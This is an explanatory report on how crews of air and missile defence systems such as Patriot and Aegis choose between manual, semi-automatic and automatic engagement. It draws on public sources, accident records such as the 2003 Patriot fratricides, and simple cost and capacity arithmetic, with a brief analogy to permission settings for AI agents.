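# How operators use adjustable autonomy settings in weapon systems

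## Manual, semi-automatic and automatic engagement

Air and missile defence systems detect approaching aircraft, missiles and drones, identify which are dangerous, and shoot at those. Many of these systems let the crew choose how much the machine does by itself. The settings range from a person picking each target and ordering each shot to the machine firing at whatever meets its criteria unless somebody stops it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, use estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to conclude that at least 89 states operate air defence systems.

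Engineers call this arrangement adjustable autonomy. It exists because the machine is much faster than its crew but is sometimes wrong about what it has found. If the crew decides when to fire, it may act too late to save the ship or base, but leaving the decision to the machine may result in shooting down an airliner or an ally. People who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as editing code) now face a similar choice when they set which actions the program may take without asking. The settings available on weapons are fairly well documented, but information about how crews used them is much harder to find.

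### One object, five steps

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing at it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the usual military names for it, "detect-to-engage sequence" and "kill chain", in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Five steps are enough to compare the settings: detect, classify (what is it?), identify (whose is it?), decide whether to fire, and fire. The engagement mode is the setting that determines which of these steps the machine does without a person.

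| Step | Manual mode | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person finds the object, by eye or on a radar screen | The machine finds and tracks it | The machine finds and tracks it |
| Classify | A person judges from speed, height and course | The machine classifies; a person can correct it | The machine classifies; a person can correct it |
| Identify | A person weighs radio replies, flight plans and reports | The machine or a person labels it friend or enemy | The machine or a person labels it friend or enemy |
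| Decide | A person selects the target | The machine ranks the targets; a person approves each one | The machine selects; a person can veto |
| Fire | A person orders the shot | The machine fires after approval | The machine fires unless a person stops it |

The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement by Patriot, the Army's truck-mounted missile system, into nine stages. When an aircraft flies toward a Patriot battery, the radar detects it and the computer opens a track, with no human action in either of the system's two modes. The crew intervenes this early only if something is unusual. For example, when jamming interferes with the radar, an operator compares two traces on the screen and enters a judgement about what kind of track it is.

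The computer identifies an aircraft by adding points for friendly signs and subtracting them for hostile ones. These signs include the aircraft's position relative to safe corridors and forbidden zones, its speed, any jamming, and its answer to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically). If the total is low enough, the computer labels the aircraft "hostile". The point values come in three fixed sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. An operator can override the label with a switch, but a valid reply on the secure IFF channel changes even a manually assigned label back to friend.

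The computer next estimates which defended sites the aircraft threatens and how long the battery has left to act, which is the aircraft's time to reach the site minus the missile's flight time. It places the aircraft on a ranked list and re-evaluates the list every second.

The two modes are the same up to this point. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to press a switch for each target, normally working down the list from the top. In automatic mode, a countdown runs beside the target's number, and the battery launches when it reaches zero. The crew can build a pause of 0 to 30 seconds, called the "operator override time", into that countdown. Automatic mode can therefore give the crew half a minute to object or no guaranteed pause at all. Before launch, the computer sends one last IFF challenge and cancels the shot if a friend answers. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the computer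 skips this check.

The difference between the two modes is one press of a switch, and the person pressing it relies mostly on results the machine has already produced. In course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies the target and makes the decision, and an assistant fires the missile.

Patriot has no fully manual engagement mode, but an operator can select any track by hand, relabel it hostile if necessary and order a shot, even in automatic mode. A naval gunner in the Second World War is a clearer example of fully manual engagement. The gunner kept an aircraft in the sights and fired at it, and the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected only for where the aircraft would be when the shells arrived.

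Two other pairs of terms distinguish semi-automatic from automatic engagement. A person is "in the loop" if the machine does its part and then waits for human action, and "on the loop" if the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can abort. Work uses the terms this way, and so does John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Laboratory researchers in automation call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception.

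Usage varies. Bode and Watts call a mode manual whenever the operator authorises the launch, which includes what the Army calls semi-automatic. In a scale of human control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they also class approval before firing as "on the loop", although they call it "in the loop" when they describe how an air defence system operates. They use the stricter label because, when a system works at machine speed, a required approval can amount in practice to a veto with a time limit. That is a fair point about what people can manage, but it is easier to study separately from what the switch does. In this report, a crew is in the loop if nothing fires without its approval, however hurried.

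### Four things that govern firing

The engagement mode and the software's target criteria, such as Patriot's zones, corridors and point values, both affect whether a system launches a missile. If the criteria are narrow, a battery in automatic mode may have almost no targets to engage.

A fire inhibit is a switch or status that prevents firing regardless of mode. Patriot has several. The control station can operate a launcher only after the launcher's crew turns a keyed switch to "remote", and an operator can put a hold on a single target.

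Finally, the rules of engagement are orders that set when a crew may fire. They bind people and do not affect the machine unless someone enters them. Patriot crews can enter a rough version, called the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets. Under "weapons free", the automatic mode may engage both unknown and hostile aircraft. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing, though an operator may still fire at a hostile aircraft manually. If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to "tight". An order from headquarters can thus become another criterion in the software, so the rules of engagement and the software's criteria are not fully separate.

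A crew can tighten the engagement mode while loosening the weapons control status, or the reverse. A battery in automatic mode will not fire by itself at all if the whole sky is at weapons hold. In the middle of a raid, a tired operator of a semi-automatic battery at weapons free might press the switch for each target in the order the computer lists them. This second battery has a human in the loop and the first does not, yet the second will launch more missiles with little human thought behind them. Patriot also has a separate automatic or manual setting for identification. The Army's rules imply that a crew could combine automatic engagement, manual identification and weapons tight. The system would then fire unprompted, but only at aircraft that someone had labelled hostile.

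Such mixtures occur in war. Hawley recounts that in 2003, after a Patriot unit shot down an allied jet, commanders had launchers put on standby while the engagement mode stayed on automatic. Standby was then almost the only thing preventing the system from firing, so taking a launcher off standby could amount to firing it.

The mode alone is weak evidence of how much control people had. Habits and training add more variation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways.

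### Where the switch came from

As aircraft became faster between the world wars, gunners lost much of the time they had needed to work out where to aim, and during the Second World War the US Navy invested in computers to help them. According to Work, the next push for automation came from the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then from the fear of atomic bombers. SAGE, the network that directed the air defence of the United States from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into aircraft tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach each aircraft, but the operators still gave the order to engage. In 1956 the Navy began developing a smaller system of the same kind for its task forces.

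Missiles soon became the greater worry at sea. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water, where ships detect them late. Bode and Watts connect that loss to a series of short-range defences that could react automatically. Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun, became operational in 1980, within two years of the French Crotale and the Soviet AK-630M. Crews can run modernised versions of all three in manual or automatic mode. Several systems of this class reportedly take around six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode.

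Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes have different origins. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the concept to 1961, as a mobile replacement for the older Hawk and Nike Hercules missiles. According to Hawley, the finished system was only slightly more automated than Hawk when in semi-automatic mode. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the company had adapted the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard, the American ballistic missile defence that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's only job was to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once it was authorised to begin, its computer controlled the battle. Patriot operated in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentifications were more likely.

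If the engineer was right, the Patriot that reached Army units in January 1984 had one switch that selected between two designs. That would help explain Hawley's complaint that the automatic mode was mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which a crew could influence the computer's reasoning. The Army's 1987 manual describes more ways to intervene than this suggests (the override pause, holds on single targets, relabelling), but crews would have had to use them within seconds.

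The Navy's Aegis system for air and missile defence, from the same decade, gave its crews four settings instead of two. Both systems had selectable settings, rather than always running automatically, because the same crew might face very different conditions in the air. Work describes the automatic modes as a way to cope with raids too large for human operators, and stresses that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended area.

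### Switching, drift and pulling back

People describe several different changes as a move toward autonomy, or away from it, and the evidence looks different for each.

Crews can switch modes in seconds during an attack. They switch to automatic because missiles are approaching, and may switch back an hour later. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks they had little alternative, because the steps of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too quick for a person to work through.

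Drift is a slower, lasting shift toward more automation in the usual setting, the one a crew finds when it comes on watch. Hawley sees drift in the Army after 1991, when success against the Scuds led to complacency and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley observed this closely but also argued against it at the time, in a paper drafted in 1992, and so has a stake in how it is judged. The account gives no year-by-year figures for the settings batteries used.

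Commanders restrict a weapon system's autonomy after an accident, and may do so without changing its mode. After the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was a change in the rules of engagement, so a record of switch positions would not show it.

These patterns can occur in any combination. A ship's crew might switch to automatic in every raid for twenty years without drifting, as long as it always switched back. Drift can also happen without any dramatic switch, because each new watch keeps the setting it inherits. Distinguishing the patterns requires a long-term record of the settings and the threats at the time, including days when nothing happened.

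Growth in what machines can do does not by itself show that crews select different settings. Bode and Watts argue that decades of upgrades have made human control over air defences less and less meaningful. Their catalogue of 28 systems documents a great deal of automation, but not how often crews turned it on. They acknowledge that automated functions may stay latent, and that outsiders cannot be sure under which rules of engagement crews used them.

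### Limits of the public record

Militaries classify the logs that would settle most of these questions. The Patriot manual omits the point values for identification and refers readers to a secret companion volume. Bode and Watts had to build their catalogue from manufacturers' marketing, ministry press releases, think-tank reports and the defence press. These sources can be inaccurate, since a company may exaggerate a product's autonomy to customers and understate it before the United Nations, and neither companies nor ministries are keen to publicise failed tests.

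Accidents are the main exception. When a battery shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators question the crew and reconstruct who pressed what, and some of this becomes public. Bode and Watts therefore base their analysis of human operators on five shoot-downs, which offered more information about the people at the consoles than most entries in their catalogue. Uneventful use of automatic mode produces no report, and neither, as a rule, does an operator in semi-automatic mode rightly declining the computer's recommendation.

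Accident reports show which mode a crew was using, but they almost never give the number of shots crews fired in each mode overall. Without that number, accident counts can't show which mode is more dangerous. If nine of ten known accidents had happened in automatic mode, but crews also fired nine of every ten shots in that mode, the accidents would be no evidence that the mode itself raised the risk. Near misses are not much help either. For the 1991 war, Hawley cites only "anecdotal reports" that the automatic mode nearly led Patriot crews to fire on their own side.

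## When time pressure favours the automatic setting

There are no public counts of shots by mode, so the public record doesn't show which setting works better. Analysts can still work out when a careful crew should switch to automatic, and then compare that with what crews did. They need only arithmetic to estimate how many threats people can handle before time runs out, and whether the hits that automatic fire prevents outweigh the friendly aircraft it shoots down.

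### How many threats a crew can handle

A missile that radar detects 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, will arrive in 100 seconds. If the defenders' interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it, the crew has 90 seconds to act. A crew that works on one target at a time can handle about W/s threats that appear together, rounded down, where W is the time the crew has to act and s is the time it needs for one engagement, both in seconds.

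If the crew has 90 seconds (W) and needs 45 seconds per missile (s), it can handle two missiles. If three appear at once, the third gets through however well the crew performs. If semi-automatic aids halve s to 22.5 seconds, the crew can handle four missiles, but not a fifth. Only automatic mode removes the crew's working time from the calculation. The machine's own limits, such as the number of loaded launchers, still apply.

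Speed matters as much as the number of targets. A missile flying twice as fast arrives in 50 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds to engage it. The unaided crew needs 45 seconds per engagement, so it can't complete even one. Automatic mode may therefore be the only workable setting even against a single fast target, which is roughly Hawley's view of the Scud engagements of 1991.

The formula assumes that people work at a steady pace until time runs out. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) ran an experiment that nearly tests this in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. Volunteers had two minutes to label every object on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, using a decision tree. Each label took 9 to 15 seconds in early trials, so W/s is 10 at 12 seconds per label. The volunteers' accuracy with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects roughly matched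 a simple model in which a person labels up to ten objects with the tree and the rest are labelled at random.

Someone who follows the decision tree correctly catches 87% of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6% of harmless ones. With 15 objects, the model implies that the person catches about 75% and mislabels about 20%. The simpler automatic classifier in the same study caught 81% and mislabelled 18%, however many objects there were. The person is therefore clearly better with up to ten objects and slightly worse with fifteen. The exact number at which the classifier becomes better is uncertain, because the model matches the measured rates only to within ten percentage points. The researchers also excluded ten of the 28 volunteers for finishing too few objects, which makes the human results look better.

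### Weighing misses against mistaken shots

Switching to automatic can increase an overloaded crew's capacity, but the machine may fire at friendly aircraft that a person would have spared. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to weigh both considerations together. They compare a person with a machine at detecting failures, using each one's chances of a miss and a false alarm, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit of right ones, and how common failures are. In air defence, a hostile track takes the place of a failure.

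| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that a track is hostile |
| m, m′ | The chance that a hostile track gets through under manual control (m) or automatic control (m′) |
| f, f′ | The chance of firing at a friendly track under manual control (f) or automatic control (f′) |
| L | The cost of a hit by a hostile missile or aircraft |
| K | The cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft |

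"Manual control" here covers any setting in which a person must approve the shot. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per track is pmL + (1 − p)fK under manual control and pm′L + (1 − p)f′K under automatic control. Automatic is better when

p(m − m′)L > (1 − p)(f′ − f)K

Multiplying both sides by the number of tracks makes the rule plainer. The left side becomes the number of hostile tracks that the crew would miss and the machine would stop, multiplied by the harm from a hit. The right side becomes the number of friendly tracks that the machine would shoot and the crew would spare, multiplied by the harm from that error.

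The capacity calculation gives a minimum for m. If six missiles arrive together and the crew can handle four, m is at least one third. A raid also raises p, since a larger share of the tracks on the screen are hostile, so both m and p increase the left side.

Kaza and colleagues make the person's error rates depend on the number of tracks in this way, but their program assigns tracks individually instead of switching the whole screen at once. It calculates how much the expected cost would fall if a person took each track, and refers only the tracks with the largest reductions. In a second experiment, with 14 usable participants, this produced lower costs than referring tracks at random. A battery with two modes can't copy the method exactly, but narrower target criteria or a hold on one doubtful track would bring it closer.

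The balance can also change during a single decision. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a mathematical analysis of an engine failure during take-off, when a pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, interpret it and begin to brake. The analysis accounts for false alerts, pilot error and the consequences of acting late. It finds that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below the speed at which stopping becomes unsafe. Close to that speed, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have it depends on the circumstances. The comparison with air defence is loose because a take-off carries no risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft, but an air defence crew also has less time left to act the longer it deliberates.

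### The base rate in Iraq, 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly jets, after the system misidentified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

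Two errors in 41,000 sorties is one per 20,500, or about 0.005%. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, divides the same two errors by the 11 engagements that American batteries carried out and gets 18%. The Defense Science Board points out that, with some 60 batteries deployed, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, which makes the error rate per sighting lower still. The risk per sortie matters to a pilot, but someone deciding how far to trust the next launch needs the share of launches that went wrong, and Patriot did badly on that measure. Eleven engagements are a small sample, however, so a standard 95% interval around the 18% runs from about 2% to 52%.

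The two percentages differ so much because enemies were rare. In the table below, the error rate stays at one per 20,500 sorties, traffic stays at 41,000 sorties, and the batteries engage every enemy missile. Only the number of missiles changes.

| Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

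The machine is equally accurate in every row. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, the machine has thousands of chances to make a mistake, even with a tiny error rate, while the number of correct engagements is limited by the few enemies present.

Automatic fire may still have been the right choice in 2003. Under the expected-cost rule, that depends on how many of the nine missiles would have got through under manual control. Suppose that crews would have spared both friendly jets. If they would have missed one missile, automatic fire was worthwhile only if one hit was worse than losing both jets. If they would have missed all nine, it was worthwhile as long as a hit was worse than two ninths of the loss of one jet. Nine missiles in a month were unlikely to create a queue, so the case for automatic fire depends mostly on whether a crew could complete even one ballistic missile engagement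 in time. The coalition also feared chemical warheads, which would have made a hit worse. A rule that allowed automatic fire only against ballistic missiles would not have protected the jet that the system misidentified as one.

The choice is clearer on a quiet day or during a mass attack. At the 2003 average of about 1,370 friendly sorties a day, and with one error per 20,500 sorties, automatic mode would shoot down a friendly aircraft about every 15 days. If no missiles come, it prevents no losses in return, so manual control is better regardless of how one weighs missile hits against friendly losses, provided the crew makes fewer such errors.

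Suppose that 20 missiles arrive together while 50 friendly aircraft are in the air. A crew that can handle four will miss 16. If the machine stops all 20, it prevents 16 more hits than the crew would, with an expected loss of 50/20,500, or about 0.0024, friendly aircraft. Automatic mode is then better unless losing one friendly aircraft is worse than about 6,500 missile hits. Confusion in a raid would probably make the machine less accurate, but even an error rate a hundred times higher would leave the threshold at about 65 hits.

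The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion without using algebra. It found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions of 2003. It recommended giving operators more control. It also called for repairs to the IFF system, which had performed very poorly, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. Both measures would reduce the number of friendly aircraft the system fires on, making automatic mode easier to justify.

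### What a careful crew would do

The theory predicts that crews will switch up to automatic when attacks are dense and down when friendly traffic is dense.

| | Little friendly traffic | Dense friendly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Threats within the crew's capacity | Little to choose between the settings | Manual or semi-automatic |
| More threats than the crew can handle | Automatic | Depends on error rates and costs |

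The Defense Science Board expected future wars to resemble the bottom right corner, with missiles and aircraft to deal with at the same time. Friendly aircraft give the machine more chances to make a mistake, but the crew must also check each track before dismissing it, which leaves less of the 90 seconds for real missiles. Dense traffic therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against the automatic setting. A crew in this position has good reason to narrow the target criteria rather than rely on the mode switch alone.

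Some less obvious predictions follow from the same calculation. Faster missiles should push crews toward automatic mode even if attacks are no larger. Better semi-automatic aids should let crews keep up with larger raids, and so use automatic mode less. The usual setting should drift toward automation only if something in the calculation changes, for example if threats become faster or the machine gets better at recognising friendly forces. If the setting drifts while these factors stay the same, or if it is identical on quiet and busy days, the theory is missing something about how crews choose.

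### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the crew's error rates as fixed, but they depend on what the crew has been doing. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite research in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. They also warn that operators lose skills they no longer practise. A long spell in automatic mode can thus raise both m and f, and the next calculation will favour automatic mode more strongly, so a crew could drift towards it even while following the rule.

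A calculation based on averages can also hide poor performance when the machine fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models organisations that use an automated checker and keep some human checking ability in reserve. In its main illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative. During interruptions, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%, because a better checker makes it worthwhile to maintain less human ability. These results come from a model rather than real organisations, but an air defence that minimises its average losses could end up in the same position. A commander might reasonably insist on a minimum level of manual skill instead, and accept somewhat higher average losses.

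According to Hawley, Patriot's organisational culture encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Crews with these habits are unlikely to reconsider the autonomy setting each time the air traffic changes.

Because crews can be blamed, their own losses may differ from L and K. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who is alerted that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is so reliable, and checking in person so expensive, that the operator should always obey it, even when it looks false. The paper's measure of the operator's responsibility for the outcome is therefore zero. Investigators of a friendly-fire death might be less forgiving. A crew that expects punishment for shooting down a friend, but sympathy for being overwhelmed, has a reason to stay in semi-automatic mode too long.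 If the crew instead expects investigators to blame the computer for whatever happens in automatic mode, it has a reason to switch to that mode too early.

Finally, switching takes time and attention. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that people have the least capacity to deal with an automated aid when they need it most. Suppose three missiles appear together and the crew has 90 seconds to stop them. Changing the mode takes 10 seconds, and the machine then needs 5 seconds per shot. If the crew spends the first 45 seconds on one missile, it must start switching by second 70 to stop the other two. At that moment it is about halfway through its second engagement and probably not thinking about the mode. It would do better to switch as soon as it sees three missiles, or even on a warning that a raid is coming. Switching too often can also hurt performance, as very short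 cycles did in one of the laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews. A sensible crew might therefore choose a setting for the whole watch and change it less often than the formula recommends.

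## What manuals and standing orders told crews to select

The U.S. Navy teaches its Aegis crews to approve each shot while threats are few and to let the machine take over when there are too many for people to handle, which is roughly the rule that follows from the arithmetic. The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual instead left the engagement mode to each unit's procedures and advised crews to protect friendly aircraft by limiting where and at what a battery could fire.

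### Four settings on an Aegis ship

Aegis links a warship's radar to its missiles and other weapons, and by 2018 more than eighty American ships carried it. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a detailed public account of the system's settings. Scharre, who had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. The last column of the table lists the times Scharre observed in the centre's simulator.

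| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Equivalent mode | Time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Target it, work the engagement and order the shot | Manual | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide and fire | Semi-automatic | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing | Semi-automatic | Not reported |
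| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets its criteria | Nothing, but a person can intervene | Automatic | A handful of heartbeats |

The name "Auto SM" is misleading, since a person still has to act before the ship fires. Auto-Special is the only mode that puts the crew on the loop, meaning that the ship can fire without their action while they supervise and can stop it.

To use any setting above Manual, the captain activates a doctrine statement, a stored rule that assigns a degree of automation to certain kinds of target. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, says these statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions", and that operators use them to control the radar as well as the weapons. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. Both can be active at once, so a ship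 can be in more than one mode at the same time. A log that recorded only "Auto-Special on" would not show whether the ship had automated its defence against one kind of missile or had automated nearly everything.

Doctrine statements let a captain assign the machine the targets that people are too slow to handle and leave the rest to the crew. This is an advantage over a single switch for the whole battery, but it does not protect friendly aircraft when the computer misclassifies them, as Patriot did in 2003.

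Months before a ship sails, a review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the likely missions, the intelligence and the region, and recommends statements to the captain for approval. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because it would face Chinese missiles instead of Iranian ones. The crew stores the statements singly or in packages. Some packages are for situations with time to judge each threat, and others are for "saturation", an attack with more threats than the operators can follow. Galluch described grouping the saturation statements so that one button activates them all. Several statements may then apply to the same track, so the crew tests beforehand how they overlap.

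The Fire Inhibit Switch works independently of all this. Before any of the ship's weapons can fire, somebody has to insert a key in the switch and turn it to the right. A red light shows that the key is in but not turned, and a green light shows that the weapons are live. Unless the key is turned, the hardware cuts the weapons off from firing voltage, so no software can launch anything.

A crew can therefore rehearse its doctrine with the weapons disabled. On arriving in a region, the sailors activate the doctrine statements and check whether anything nearby would have made the ship fire in peacetime. This helps them estimate the cost rule's f′, the machine's chance of firing at a friendly track, under real conditions. The test can only catch mistakes about traffic that passes during it, and a few ordinary days may include none of the unusual tracks that cause accidents.

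### The simulator demonstration

Galluch had a team of qualified sailors fire at simulated targets in each setting while Scharre watched. The Navy did not allow Scharre to record the exact commands.

In Manual, three sailors worked out the firing solution for a single track and reported each step as they finished it. Galluch then ordered the tactical action officer, who directs the fight for the captain, to turn the key to green, and gave the order to fire. A sailor pressed the button. Scharre timed the whole process at well under a minute. With Semi-Auto doctrine active, the computer did part of the calculation and the time fell by more than half. The team fired again with Auto SM, and the key went back to red between shots.

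In Auto-Special, the key was still at red when the target appeared, so the computer could not fire until the tactical action officer turned the key. Scharre had expected the sailors only to watch. Galluch ordered the officer to turn the key, and the missiles launched within seconds. The officer immediately turned it back. In a last run, the computer again launched by itself, and Galluch had the team destroy the missile in flight.

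These timings are close to those in the capacity calculation, where a crew working by hand could stop two missiles. Galluch also thinks manual control works for "one or two missiles or threats". But the timings are rough, because they come from one demonstration, with one target at a time, by a practised team that knew a target was coming. The heartbeats also seem to be counted from the order to turn the key, when the target was already on the screen, whereas the manual time includes all the work before that order. The gap between Auto-Special and the other settings may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looks.

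The key complicates the idea of an automatic mode more than the timings do. Even in Auto-Special, Aegis's most automatic setting, the ship cannot fire until someone turns the key from red to green, so the demonstration had a person in the loop. Turning the key makes the ship's weapons live rather than approving a particular target, and while it stays at green the computer may fire at anything that meets the criteria. An officer who turns it to green for one track and then straight back to red keeps close control of that engagement. In a raid by a dozen missiles, the officer would probably have to leave it at green to keep the speed for which the captain activated the doctrine.

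### Months at sea with no doctrine active

Galluch told Scharre that a ship does not sail with any weapons doctrine active unless it expects a fight. Galluch had deployed to the Gulf several times and was comfortable going months with no doctrine active, as long as the doctrine statements were written, tested and ready.

Manual is then the usual setting, which has little disadvantage while attacks are rare because a crew can bring up a prepared statement in seconds. Preparing statements in advance is a good answer to the worry that overloaded people have no attention to spare for changing modes, since the crew does the thinking months earlier and then only has to press a button. Somebody still has to notice in time that it needs pressing.

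Galluch wants an automatic setting partly because of the number of missiles and partly because the crew may be busy with other tasks. The ten or twelve people on watch may be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and firing guns at small boats while cruise missiles come in from different directions, and they can miss one. The capacity formula assumes the crew has nothing else to do. On Galluch's account, a ship with a busy crew might need Auto-Special against a handful of missiles that the same sailors could comfortably handle if they had no other tasks.

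### The Patriot manual of 1987

The U.S. Army covered the choice of engagement mode in one sentence of its manual, under which operators select automatic or semi-automatic "according to the TSOP", the unit's tactical standing operating procedures. A battery next to a busy air corridor could therefore have had different procedures from one covering troops in the field, and both would have complied with the manual.

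The Army was more definite about identification. It called automatic identification the preferred method, because a computer with properly chosen criteria labels aircraft faster, more reliably and more consistently than people do. Batteries were to use it even when a higher headquarters held the authority to identify aircraft. The operators could then concentrate on special cases, such as an aircraft that the computer had labelled hostile or unknown but that answered on Mode 3, an ordinary transponder code that airliners also use. The officer might have to relabel that aircraft as a friend by hand.

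Even in semi-automatic mode, the operator had little freedom under the manual to choose what to shoot and when. The operator was to follow the order of the computer's list, and to fire only after one timer showed that an intercept had a high chance of success and before a second timer showed that it was too late. When the computer changed its ranking, the list on the screen did not reorder itself. Instead, a target's number began to blink, and the operator had to press a switch again to see the new order. A busy operator could easily have approved targets in an outdated order.

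In automatic mode, the computer would fire on schedule even if it predicted that hills would hide the target before the missile arrived. The manual recommended that the operator delay such an engagement and wait for a clear shot, for instance when the aircraft was 40 to 50 kilometres away and did not yet threaten any defended site.

The manual's advice on weapons control status, Patriot's rough version of the rules of engagement, comes closest to the theory. To give friendly aircraft the most protection, the manual recommended weapons hold over the whole area, with few or no exceptions. If there were few enemy aircraft and friendly ones still needed a high degree of protection, it recommended weapons tight. It reserved weapons free for a designated free-fire zone, where the aim was to engage as many hostile and unknown targets as possible. A battalion could also set hold zones around refuelling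 areas and fighter patrols.

That advice depends on the mix of friendly and enemy aircraft, which under the cost rule should also decide the engagement mode. But the advice takes effect through the software's criteria. If crews followed the manual, they would have changed the zones on their screens when friendly traffic rose, and might have left the mode switch where it was. The switch positions alone would not show this care.

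Scharre argues that Aegis automation reflects the intent of the ship's captain, while Patriot's reflects the intent of designers who wrote its rules years earlier. The 1987 Patriot manual supports only part of this. Crews could not change Patriot's point values for identification, and the manual has no equivalent of an Aegis statement that sets automatic fire for one kind of target and semi-automatic fire for another. Units did, however, enter their own safe corridors, forbidden zones and defended sites, rank those sites by importance, and choose whether to count some behaviour, such as jamming, as hostile. Scharre is describing the Patriot of 2003, sixteen years after the manual. The Army also wrote the manual with attacks by large numbers of aircraft in mind, so it is a poor guide to what units later ordered against ballistic missiles.

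### A captain or a lieutenant

On an Aegis ship, only the captain has the authority to activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate it to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in written official orders. When Galluch took command of the destroyer *Ramage*, he had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships. Scharre contrasts this with the first Patriot shoot-down of 2003, when a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training had to make the decision.

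The two officers differ greatly in experience, but they were also making different decisions. A captain who activates doctrine decides how much the system may do on its own, while the lieutenant decided about a single shot. The captain's closer counterpart in a Patriot unit is whoever approved its standing procedures, and the lieutenant's counterpart on a ship is the tactical action officer.

The crew in the Patriot van also had less to decide than the comparison suggests. Under the 1987 manual, an officer and an enlisted operator sat at two consoles, one for engagements and the other for protecting friendly aircraft. The battery's computer automatically accepted changes to the weapons control status from the battalion. The Army also preferred the battalion to enter shared data, such as defended sites and identification criteria, and send it to every battery by data link. But the battalion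 could engage targets automatically through a battery only if the switch in that battery's van was set to automatic mode.

No one in the Patriot van had helped shape the policy. A ship's captain has known the ship's doctrine since the review board met and is aboard when the missiles arrive, whereas a Patriot lieutenant had procedures, a link to battalion and perhaps a few seconds to decide.

The two systems also have their keys in different places. On the ship, the tactical action officer can turn the key between one shot and the next. Patriot's keyed switches were on the launchers, which stood 120 to 1,000 metres from the radar. The launcher's crew turned the key when the commander authorised it and then had one minute to get clear. Nobody in the van could use that key to release a single shot and lock the launcher again. The operators could stop everything by switching off the radar, which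 destroyed any missiles in flight but also wiped out every track the battery had.

### Guns and decoys at close range

Short-range defences leave less time for a person to approve a shot. Bode and Watts's catalogue lists two modes for the Phalanx gun, an automatic one and a manual one in which a person authorises the shot. Some weapons of this class reportedly take about six seconds to fire in automatic mode, so a person who needed another six seconds to approve the shot would double the time.

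The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System connects weapons such as Phalanx with a ship's radars, its IFF equipment and its receivers for enemy radar signals. Crews can use it only for advice, in which case it combines the sensors' reports into one set of tracks, ranks the threats and recommends when to engage and with what. In automatic mode, it also carries out the response, which can involve any combination of firing weapons, transmitting jamming signals and launching decoys or chaff (clouds of metallic strips that produce false radar echoes).

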